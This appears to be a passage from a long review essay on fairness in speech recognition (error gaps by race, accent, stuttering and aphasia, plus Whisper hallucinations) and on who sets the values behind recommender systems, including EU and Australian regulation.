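Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average error rate is 30% for Black speakers and 18% for white speakers. Noise adds 10 points to any speaker's error rate, and it affects 60% of the Black speakers' clips and 20% of the white speakers'. Noise then accounts for (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 4 points of the 12-point gap, and the gap after adjusting for noise is 8 points.

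Whether the adjusted gap of 8 points or the unadjusted gap of 12 is the better answer depends on where the noise came from. If the researchers happened to record one group on old cassettes, the extra 4 points don't reflect how the product works for its users, and adjustment rightly removes them. But if people in one group tend to have cheaper phones or noisier workplaces, their error rate really is 12 points higher, and the adjusted figure would leave out a third of the harm.

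Adjusting for dialect is even riskier. In the 2020 data, clips with more features of African American English had more errors, so a regression that included those features would probably shrink the racial gap considerably without improving the service for people who speak that way. Engineers can use the adjusted figure to help find the cause, but they need the raw figure to see who is getting bad service.

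Raw differences between groups can be misleading. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this gap to ethnicity, because the native English speakers in the dataset were disproportionately Black or Native American. Comparing native and non-native speakers within each ethnic group would test that explanation.

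Adjustment also requires comparable recordings. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) compares two collections of interviews after matching speakers by age and gender, and clips by length. The matched clips shared only 250 two-word phrases and 39 three-word phrases, and the collections still differed in recording quality and in how people had transcribed them.

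When everyone reads the same script, as in Fair-Speech, differences in what people say can't explain the gaps in error rates. But people reading a script aren't using their own grammar, so the test can miss errors that a system would make when transcribing their conversations.

### Scarce data, pronunciation and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues thought the racial gap was probably due to too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. Text in African American English is also scarce, making up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models, according to an estimate cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026).

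Developers also test less on unfamiliar accents, so they may not notice when a new system gets worse. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on the systems they tested, and only 12 dealt with accents at all. Meta's MMS, whose developers wanted to cover more languages, made 65 more errors per 100 words than an earlier system on one set of recordings of English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda. Accuracy on mainstream American English never fell by that much.

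More balanced data may not be enough to close the gaps. Mojarad and Tang describe research on Irish in which a recogniser still performed unequally across dialects after training on equal amounts of each. Engineering choices unrelated to training data can also contribute. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) mentions that telephone codecs, the software that shrinks audio for transmission, degrade women's speech more than men's.

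The best evidence that pronunciation matters is the 2020 comparison of identical phrases, in which only the sound differed. The comparison could not show much about dialect grammar because it left out any phrase that only one group would say.

Scott and colleagues attribute the gap to how speakers pronounce particular vowels, for example saying "pin" and "pen" alike or "cot" and "caught" differently. Their evidence is thin. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made for African American speakers coincided with the three features they tabulate, and the white speakers distinguished "cot" from "caught" almost as often as the African American speakers did.

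Mojarad and Tang tested how a feature of grammar and a feature of pronunciation affect speech recognition errors, using 10,036 utterances by 223 African Americans. The first was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The second was dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the dropped consonant did, which mostly affected the word it was in. When both occurred, their effects added up, and neither clearly made the other worse.

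However, the researchers could measure the grammar much more accurately than the pronunciation. People checked every missing verb, but software labelled the dropped consonants. The software agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%, and the annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Mislabelled examples reduce the measured difference between the two pronunciations, so the true effect of dropped consonants could be larger. The five models were also small or old by current standards. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

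### Do language models make the gap wider?

A recogniser can make errors on a dialect because its language model treats standard English as more probable. Koenecke and colleagues tested this explanation using perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a phrase harder to predict. With GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Over all the clips, though, Black speakers' words had a lower perplexity than white speakers' (45 against 55), partly because they used fewer different words. The researchers concluded that the problem was mainly in how the systems processed sound. They had to use public language models because the companies did not release their own.

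Concern about gaps between speakers has grown now that many recognisers use large language models to write transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues found that these models did not widen ethnic gaps. The ratio between the worst- and best-served groups was 2.3 to 3.7 for five recognisers built on large language models, and 3.1 to 4.0 for three versions of Whisper, which learned to write from transcripts alone.

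A direct comparison of Black and white speakers is less reassuring. In the same published figures, the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' ranges from 1.3 to 3.7 for the recognisers with large language models and from 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper. But Black speakers' lowest error rate, 8.5%, came with one of the language-model recognisers. The recognisers were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

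Whisper's large-v3 version made more errors on Indian-accented English (19.0%) than a much smaller version did (17.6%), because it often added words that nobody had said. It turned a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and sometimes repeated a phrase over and over. Added words made up half of its errors for Indian speakers but were rare for American and Canadian speakers.

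### Why engineers can't simply remove the accent

If accents cause recognition errors, removing the information about accent while keeping the words might reduce them. Parekh (2026) tried this in *ACES*, using a small Wav2Vec2 model and 700 clips in seven accents. A simple classifier could identify the accent with 96% accuracy from eight combinations of the model's internal values. Parekh halved the strength of those combinations and ran the recogniser again.

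The average error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. The error rate for Welsh speakers rose by 0.7 points, while the rate for American speakers barely changed. These changes are too small, especially from one model, to show that the method is harmful, but there is no sign that it helps.

Lin and colleagues explain that traits such as accent are harder to remove from speech than gendered words are from text. An editor can delete a gendered word and leave the rest of the text intact, but in speech the same sounds carry the accent and the words, so weakening the accent can also blur the words.

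### Making a model smaller can hurt one group

Companies often shrink a model so that it runs faster and costs less. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from a speech recogniser's encoder, the part that processes sound. The encoder came from Whisper and originally had 32 layers. After each cut, they retrained the component that connects the encoder to a language model, then tested the recogniser on Fair-Speech.

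| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

Removing two layers seems to make the model slightly more accurate on average, but it makes the model less accurate for Black speakers, who already had the most errors. An engineer who looked only at the average would approve the change. After eight layers are removed, the difference in error rates has nearly doubled, while the ratio is slightly lower than at the start.

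Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 0.9-point rise for Black speakers after the first cut might not recur in another training run. The pattern was also different on the Common Voice recordings. The error rate for Indian or South Asian accents stayed at about 1.4 times the rate for American accents, although the difference grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points. The average error rate got worse from the first cut, so an engineer would have had some warning.

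### Which remedies have worked?

No company appears to have published error rates for different groups of speakers from before and after a specific fix to a live product. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues urged companies to report their progress regularly. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell which fixes have narrowed the gaps that users experience.

The closest evidence comes from downloadable models. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 had lower error rates than the small version for both Black speakers (10.2%, down from 18.6%) and white speakers (9.4%, down from 10.5%), which narrowed the gap from 8.1 percentage points to 0.8. But large-v3 is also the version that outputs words that Indian speakers didn't say, so a larger model can't be recommended as a general solution.

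Extra training helps most reliably when engineers aim it at the speakers with the highest error rates. Kolluri and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which training Whisper further for under-represented speakers lowered their error rates. In their own experiment, further training on general recordings cut the average error rate from 21.6% to 17.7% and helped every group, but it also raised the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' from 1.99 to 2.20, because Asian speakers gained proportionally more.

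Finding suitable recordings is a practical obstacle. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes how Google researchers used a small set of interviews and YouTube clips to train software to identify African American English. The software can then find similar speech in a large store of audio, which can be used to train speech recognition systems. Engineers don't have to label everything by hand, but the software will tend to miss speakers who sound unlike those in the original examples.

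*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers and argues that better training data is only part of the answer. Annotators who don't know the dialect may mislabel it, and tests based on standard English can miss the resulting errors. The paper also calls for speakers of African American English to have a say in how developers collect the data and judge the system.

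As a simpler safeguard, Kolluri and colleagues suggest making the error rate of the worst-served group an explicit condition for releasing a smaller model. The version with two layers removed would have failed this condition, despite performing better on average.

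## Does an equal error rate mean speech systems serve people equally?

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, so a system can harm one group more than another even when their error rates are the same. Suppose two doctors with different accents dictate the same instruction for a patient to take home: "You should not stop taking the blue tablets."

| | Transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
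| Doctor A | You should not stop taking the blue tablet | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Doctor B | You should now stop taking the blue tablets | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

Doctor A's patient will hardly notice the mistake, but Doctor B's may stop taking a medicine they need. If a recogniser tends to make trivial errors with one accent and dangerous ones with another, its average error rate can be the same for both even though the risks differ.

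### Scoring the meaning or the result

One alternative is to score how well a transcript preserves the speaker's meaning. A neural network turns each text into a series of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the score measures how close the transcript's numbers are to those for what the person said. But Doctor B's transcript is about the same tablets and shares seven of its eight words with the original, so the network may treat the two as close in meaning.

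*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing scores track clinical harm. The researchers collected 298 patient remarks that commercial speech recognisers had got at least partly wrong. The remarks came from 21 real phone calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the patient's words and judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, how seriously.

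Most scores were only slightly lower for transcripts with serious errors than for those with harmless ones. Meaning-based scores did best, word error rate was less consistent, and overlap scores such as BLEU did worst.

Ellis and colleagues then prompted a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make the same judgement, and it matched the clinicians' agreed verdict in 45 of 50 test cases. The clinicians had initially disagreed on about a fifth of all cases, mostly over whether an error had a minimal impact or none. The result is promising, but 50 cases is a small test, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company whose automated agent made the cataract calls. The researchers also did not report whether the model judges errors equally well for speakers with different accents, as a fairness test would require.

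Meaning-based scores have a similar limitation. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) notes that researchers developed them mainly on typical speech, so their behaviour is less certain on speech from people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the muscles used in speaking.

Another approach is to check whether the system did what the person wanted. In the previous section's example, the transcript "turn of the chicken light" has an error rate of 40%, but an assistant that still turns off the kitchen light has succeeded. Ellis and colleagues mention a method for Amazon's Alexa that separates errors affecting a key name or action from minor ones. Such scores only work for a clear task, which an ordinary conversation doesn't have. They can also count a request as a success even if the person had to make it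 four times.

### The work of being understood

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked people what they do when speech recognition fails. The 215 participants all spoke varieties of English that tend to be neglected in speech technology, and all said they regularly used voice technology. Of these, 86 were in Atlanta (most of them Black), 61 on the Gulf Coast (including speakers of French Creole), 43 in Miami Beach (many with Caribbean backgrounds) and 25 in Tucson (most of them Native American). They all answered the same questions, in an interview or online, between July 2023 and August 2025.

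| Response to a failure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat themselves | 83% |
| Speak louder | 73% |
| Slow down | 71% |
| Enunciate more | 67% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 27% |
| Ask another person to operate it | 22% |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down and enunciating leave out Atlanta, where an earlier questionnaire asked about changes in speech as a single item. 58% of respondents there said they changed the way they spoke.

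More than half of participants felt that the technology excluded them culturally or ethnically. A Gulf Coast participant reported using "my white voice" with Siri to get a quick response. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and felt this compromised a natural way of speaking. In Tucson, a Navajo speaker always wondered "what am I doing wrong", while recognising that the technology was at fault. Someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

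Liang and Wassink conclude that error counts leave out much of the harm, including the effort users put into monitoring their own speech and the inadequacy they feel when a machine keeps failing. They want evaluations to include users' experiences and emotions as well as accuracy.

The study documents these burdens well, but it can't show how unequal they are. It had no comparison group of people who speak mainstream American English, many of whom also repeat themselves to machines. It also didn't measure participants' error rates, so the burden might shrink a lot if the systems became equally accurate for everyone. The finding that 50% "stop using" the technology is hard to interpret because all the participants were regular users, so some probably meant that they give up on a particular occasion or device.

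Still, the answers give a reason to distrust equal error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser gets 20% of words wrong when people in one group speak naturally, but 8% when they put on a careful voice, the same rate as for everybody else. If the company tests it on recordings from real use, where most of the first group have learned to use the careful voice, it will find almost no gap, and the recordings won't include people who have stopped using the system.

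Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of pressure "coerced linguistic assimilation". In one study in their review, older Black adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information changed how they spoke, held back from speaking or lost trust in the assistant. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers, and only 2 from linguistics. The affected speakers did not define fairness or lead an audit in any of the 31 technical papers. The review left out reports that communities published themselves, so it may understate their involvement.

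In Liang and Wassink's study, 76% of participants were willing to provide voice samples to improve the systems, so lack of interest doesn't explain the absence. One participant who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" because of the technology agreed to help but expected to be paid.

### Speakers whom averages miss

A recogniser can fail people before it transcribes a word. It has to decide when someone has finished speaking, and it may treat a long pause as the end. Lin and colleagues point out that this can exclude people even if the system would have recognised their words correctly. Software that works out who is speaking can also drop children's voices or merge them with other people's.

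Error rates don't capture all the problems that people who stutter have with speech systems. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 study, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, in which a recogniser in public use had a word error rate of 19.8% for people who stutter and cut off 23.8% of their utterances. A test on complete recordings would miss these interruptions. In a survey reported in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% of people who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools at all. Two-thirds of the 16 people who stutter interviewed for *STEAMROLLER* (2026) stressed the need for instant correction in settings such as phone calls and job interviews.

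Averages can also hide large differences within a group. Aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, ranges from occasional trouble finding a word to almost no speech. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial systems on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it.

| Speakers | Average word error rate |
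|---|---|
| Without aphasia | 7% |
| Fluent aphasia | 13% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 21% |
| Global aphasia (the most severe type, 12 people) | 31% |

OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of the six systems for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe, so the best product depends on the type of aphasia a person has. Mei and colleagues also had to change Microsoft's default setting, which stopped transcription during long pauses, so their figures probably overstate how well Microsoft's product works for customers who keep the default. They made the transcripts in October 2023, and current products may rank differently.

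A more basic problem is that people disagree about what a correct transcript looks like. Suppose someone who stutters says, "C- c- can you um call call my sister." One recogniser transcribes every sound, and another outputs "Can you call my sister".

| | Compared with a verbatim transcript | Compared with the intended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser that writes every sound | 0% | 80% |
| Recogniser that writes the clean sentence | 44% | 0% |

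Whether each recogniser rates as perfect or poor depends on which standard is used. All six people with aphasia who told Mei and colleagues their preference wanted the cleanest transcript. In the survey of people who stutter, most also found the intended sentence more useful, while speech therapists preferred verbatim transcripts because they need to see the disfluencies. But *Cripping AI* (2026) reports that many people who stutter want the option of verbatim captions because they consider stuttering part of their identity.

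How much transcripts are cleaned before scoring can change which product ranks higher. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper beat Amazon's system when Mei and colleagues cleaned the transcripts as little as possible, but Amazon's system beat Whisper when they cleaned them the most. The average error rates for these speakers changed by at most two percentage points, so the choice matters more for close comparisons than for the gap between people with and without aphasia.

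### Sentences that nobody said

In 2023, Whisper's transcripts sometimes included whole sentences that no one had said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia. They ran each clip twice and looked for extra words that differed between the two transcripts. In one clip, someone mentioned picking up bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

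The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for people without it. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because Whisper had added violence or an illness. When a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a killing. The true rate of invented text was probably higher, because the method missed any that was the same in both transcripts of a clip.

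Word error rate rises very little when a system occasionally invents text. If 1% of ten-word sentences each gain ten invented words, the average rises by only one percentage point. Invented sentences can also be harder to notice than ordinary mistakes because they can look normal, whereas a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can probably guess that the speaker said "violins". Deaf people who rely on captions can't check them against the sound.

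Long pauses seem to contribute. They took up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% from other speakers. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript works like a language model, so when it receives little speech, it can produce likely text that nobody said.

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. Transcripts of the same clips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies contained none. Both results look better than they should because the researchers had chosen the clips for Whisper's earlier failures. Some random inventions would have disappeared on any rerun, and the other services might have failed on different clips.

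Whisper still outputs text that nobody said. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions on 42 clips of faint room noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. He also tested whether they could transcribe common hallucinations, such as "thank you for watching", when a synthetic voice actually said them.

| Version | Wrote words with nobody speaking | Transcribed phrases that a voice really said |
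|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| A Malaysian version trained to ignore noise | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malaysian version invented much less text but also missed more real speech. It produced no text for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, so this remedy might harm people who stutter. Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on the same phrases both as text to leave out and as speech to transcribe. Even his best version produced words for 47.8% of the recordings in a harder set of real audio without speech.

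Other recent systems also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR for 29.3%. These figures are not comparable with Zolkepli's, because the recordings differ. The rates also depend on what counts as text. Whisper large-v3's rate on the silent clips rises from 61.9% to 100% if a lone full stop is counted. None of these rates apply to normal conversation, where there is usually speech to transcribe.

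Automatic checks do not yet reliably detect text that a speech system has invented. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), language models used to detect invented text without a correct transcript for comparison had an F1 score of only 32.8%, where 100% would be perfect.

### When a transcript affects a decision

The best-documented use of Whisper in a sensitive setting is in Nabla, a tool that transcribes doctors' appointments. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press investigation by Burke and Schellmann, which reported that a Whisper-based version of the tool had transcribed over seven million visits for more than 30,000 clinicians. If one visit in 10,000 led to an invented sentence in a patient's notes, about 700 patients would be affected. Mei and colleagues still considered such inventions a real concern in 2026, especially for patients with aphasia. But nobody appears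 to have published a count of inventions in those notes or an independent test of Nabla's current product, so the harm is unknown.

Ordinary errors can also be dangerous in medicine. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that medical dictation software makes more mistakes with accented speech, and that dictation errors include wrong drug names and doses.

Some employers transcribe video job interviews and have software score the text. Lin and colleagues report that commercial speech recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in such interviews. Suppose applicants need 70 points to reach the next round, and transcription errors lower each second-language speaker's score by 3 points. An applicant who deserved 72 would get 69 and be rejected, even though a 3-point gap in average scores may look minor.

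Koenecke and colleagues warn that a threat invented by a speech system could count against a defendant if it appeared in the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call, though they don't report finding this in a court record. Keeping the recording and letting the defendant challenge the transcript would reduce the risk.

### Systems that speak

Speech products also talk to people, and word error rate doesn't measure whether they do so fairly. Liang and Wassink describe research by Michel and colleagues (2025) in which users felt that synthetic voices from Speechify and ElevenLabs did not represent them. One of Liang and Wassink's own participants, who had Guyanese heritage, wanted a "Caribbean Alexa" that knew both the Creole and the culture.

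Offering more accents would help only if the people who provide the voices consent. Lin and colleagues note that developers have used voice actors' recordings without permission to train synthetic voices that compete with the actors for work.

An assistant could also understand two people equally well and answer them differently. This can happen when a language model receives the audio instead of only a transcript, because a voice carries clues to the speaker's gender, age and accent. Suppose a woman and a man ask which careers suit someone who is good at maths. The assistant could recognise every word from both, for a word error rate of zero, and still suggest teaching to her and engineering to him. Researchers could test for this by recording the same questions in many voices and comparing the answers over repeated runs.

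### What to report beside the word error rate

Word error rate remains in use because anyone with a recording and a human transcript can easily calculate it and compare the result with earlier tests. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* keeps it as the main measure of wrong words for this reason. Once people agree on the correct transcript, the count is harder to dispute than an AI judge's verdict, which may also change when a company updates the model.

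It also often identifies the right group. Mei and colleagues calculated nine other scores, and people with aphasia got worse results than the comparison group on all of them. A large gap in word error rate is therefore good evidence of unequal service, but equal rates are much weaker evidence of equal service. A company that wants to show that it serves people equally should publish other figures for each group:

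| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Error rates for both verbatim and cleaned transcripts | Whether the result depends on a style that the speakers didn't choose |
| Share of utterances cut off | Whether the system lets people finish |
| Words written during silence, and real words missed | Whether the system avoids inventions only by ignoring speech |
| Share of transcripts with a serious error, as judged by people who use them | Whether one group faces more dangerous mistakes |
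| Attempts per successful request, and the share of people who give up | How much work users do to be understood |

Which measures to add to the error rate first depends on the product. A hospital should start by counting serious errors and invented text, while the maker of a voice assistant should start with how often the system cuts people off and how often they have to repeat themselves. Both tests should include recordings of people speaking as they do at home, because the way they have learned to speak to machines may hide differences between groups.

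## Who decides which values these systems serve?

Someone has to choose which of these measures matter and what score is good enough. In the companies researchers have studied, the engineers who build a system make many of these choices themselves, with little time to think about them.

### How companies choose now

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. Most were neutral about spending more, and one said that work on "important" metrics counted for more in the organisation. They based their first fairness measures on intuition and earlier projects, and typically wrote more than five new ones before a project ended. About half struggled to reuse old measures because nobody had recorded the context.

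Every company had a fairness team, but it usually joined only after engineers had started testing a model on real users. Most engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. One engineer would normally remove a single feature on request, but wanted a "broader discussion" if the advice meant a lot of work. The two groups also had trouble understanding each other. Some fairness staff came from psychology or communication and used terms the engineers didn't know, while the engineers' documents were full of abbreviations that the fairness staff had to ask about.

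The engineers found legal teams much easier to work with. Lawyers joined at the start and said which data the model must not use. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one engineer said. This suggests a value has more influence when someone with authority turns it into a definite instruction early on. But the law often sets no rule. In the United States, for example, it bans racial discrimination by a job recommender but not by a dating app, so the dating app's engineers have to set their own standard.

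The interviews date from 2022 and include only technical staff, so the fairness and legal teams did not give their side.

### Where builders and users disagree

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who worked on a Chinese platform's recommender and 20 people who used it. The platform recommends restaurants, travel and other local services.

| Value | What practitioners emphasised | What users emphasised |
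|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Accuracy, measured by clicks and purchases, with variety second | Variety and novelty, which some put ahead of accuracy |
| Privacy | Using only permitted, anonymised data | Data sharing between companies, and what the system infers about them |
| Transparency | A short reason beside each item | An explanation when something goes wrong |
| Fairness | Exposure for less popular merchants, and equally good information for every user | Paying the same price as other people, and no paid promotion |
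| Trustworthiness | Checking merchants and filtering out fake reviews | The worst cases, such as one unhygienic restaurant |

Both groups wanted merchants of equal quality to get equal exposure. But users could not tell why the platform was recommending an unfamiliar shop, and some suspected a bribe. One user said of new shops, "I always feel like they are paying a lot of money." An engineer who promotes little-known shops to make the system fairer could therefore lead users to think it is less fair.

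Users' suspicions about prices are not evidence that the platform overcharged anyone, and some admitted they had only heard of this happening elsewhere. The sample was also narrow, since none of the 20 users was over 40 and 12 were students or technical workers. Still, the interviews revealed a concern about prices that no measure of exposure or accuracy would detect.

### A list of 31 values

Stray and colleagues tried to give designers a wider choice of values. They started with four existing lists, including one from a large BBC study of its audience, and discussed the result at a workshop with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all participants were based in the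 United States. The researchers had expected this, so they added ideas from elsewhere, such as African philosophies that stress the bonds between people. They then merged and edited the entries themselves.

The 2022 list has 31 values, from privacy and mental health to tradition and environmental sustainability. It includes possible ways to measure and support most of them. For example, the measures of civic engagement include voter turnout, and one way to support civic engagement is to encourage people to vote. The 2024 version of the paper adds entertainment as a 32nd value.

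The list does not rank the values, and its creators did not intend it to be universal. They say there is no widely agreed process for deciding which values come first, how to measure them or how to settle conflicts between them.

### Who else could choose?

**Experts** can spot problems that no single user would notice, such as a gap in error rates between two groups. But nobody elected them, and they may have interests of their own. Several people who wrote the list of 31 values worked for Meta, Google or Spotify. Publishing the list and the reasoning behind it at least lets outsiders object. Overall, the case for having experts draft the options is good, but the case for letting them make the final choice is weaker.

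**User controls** let each person decide, but Stray and colleagues report that no more than a few per cent of users ever use most controls. Controls can also satisfy people without giving them any real influence. In one experiment, people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. Companies could get more people to choose by asking everyone directly, or by building the choice into something people already do, such as pressing a "respect" button on a post. Neither remedy protects other people affected by the choice, such as the candidates who lose out when a recruiter chooses a gender-biased list. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations, even when they knew about the bias.

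**Participatory design** involves the people affected, for example through user juries or workshops where participants define a measure together. But a few dozen people can't represent a billion users, and the organisers still have to decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Suppose a change to a captioning service would save 90 users one minute a day each, but make 10 users with a less common accent lose 12 minutes a day each. If all 100 vote for their own interests, the change passes by 90 to 10. If the organisers add up the minutes instead, it fails, because users would lose 120 minutes a day in total and save only 90.

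Stray and colleagues conclude that designers must make moral choices whichever voting method they use, and that some rights may need protection from other people's preferences. A small group can still notice something designers left out, even if it doesn't represent everyone. Chen and colleagues learned from only 20 users that people cared about prices.

**Elected governments** have a mandate that the others lack, and the interviews with engineers suggest that companies follow clear legal instructions. The main danger is that a government will influence what people may say or read. In the Australian debate described below, the opposition argued that heavy penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech. A law can reduce this danger by regulating how companies make decisions, or what choices they offer, without specifying which posts to favour. Recent laws in Europe and Australia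 partly do this.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has four main requirements for recommenders:

- Under Article 27, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. They must also describe any options for changing them. Small companies are generally exempt.
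- Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option for each recommender that is not based on profiling.
- Under Articles 34 and 35, these very large services must assess systemic risks at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, public debate, children and people's well-being.
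- Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit every year.

Stray and colleagues examined a draft of the Act and doubted that anyone could say what a "main parameter" is in a system with hundreds of interacting parts. The final text is clearer, but it does not expressly require a company to publish numbers such as the weight given to a reply. Stray and colleagues also pointed out that "profiling" could cover a chronological feed, since the accounts people follow reveal their interests. They suggested requiring an option that personalises using only what users explicitly choose, not their clicks or viewing time.

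The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly affects these systems when companies use them for sensitive decisions. It classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups. Ordinary music recommenders and translation apps are not on the high-risk list.

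The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The compliance deadline for hiring tools therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Australia's choice of feeds

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law that creates a "digital duty of care" and lets the government require platforms to offer a choice of feed, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The official announcement, Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, says users over 16 will choose which feed they see when they open an app, and they can keep the personalised one. This is weaker than the switch to chronological feeds by default that some coverage had described, including Hutchinson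 (2026) in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*

Campaigners had wanted feeds of followed accounts to be the default, with personalised feeds only for people who ask for them. Most experts also preferred this, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The default matters because many people never change it. But the government plans to have platforms notify both new and existing users of the choice, so the option should reach more people than a hidden setting would.

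Users who choose a feed of the accounts they follow may not see posts in chronological order. GeekRadar notes that the plan does not specify how platforms must order the posts, so a platform could still put those with the highest predicted engagement first. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, an expert adds that platforms can keep profiling people who have switched off recommendations.

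The broader duty also covers games and chatbots. Companies must address foreseeable risks of serious harm, and courts can impose a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government has announced a 12-month transition. The communications minister still has to specify which services must offer the choice of feed and how the controls should work.

The Australian Government gave the public only two weeks in September to comment on the draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

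### Can anyone check whether a company complies?

Inspectors can check a required feature much more easily than a required value:

| Legal requirement | What an inspector can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice of feed (Australia) | Whether the app still opens on the chosen feed the next day | Whether the choice does people any good |
| Offer an option without profiling (EU) | Whether the option exists and which data it uses | Whether following an account counts as profiling |
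| Explain the main parameters (EU) | Whether the explanation matches the software, given access to it | How much detail is enough |
| Reduce systemic risks (EU) | Whether the company assessed them and acted | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Address foreseeable serious harm (Australia) | What the company knew and did | Whether it should have done more |

Another Australian law makes a broad concern easier to check. The Australian Government's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* lists features, such as endless scrolling and visible "likes", that help to determine which platforms the age limit covers. Anyone with an account can look for these features, but a company could remove one and find another way to keep teenagers scrolling.

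A legal term that sounds measurable may still be ambiguous. Several proposed laws refer to "amplification", which one could define as

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of users' feeds}}{\text{share of all available posts}}$$

If extreme posts make up 1% of available posts and 2% of what users see, their amplification is 2. If extremists then flood the platform until their posts make up 4% of both, amplification falls to 1, although users see twice as many extreme posts as before. A regulator relying on this measure would record an improvement. Stray and colleagues warn of this problem and add that most recommenders have no obvious neutral baseline to use instead.

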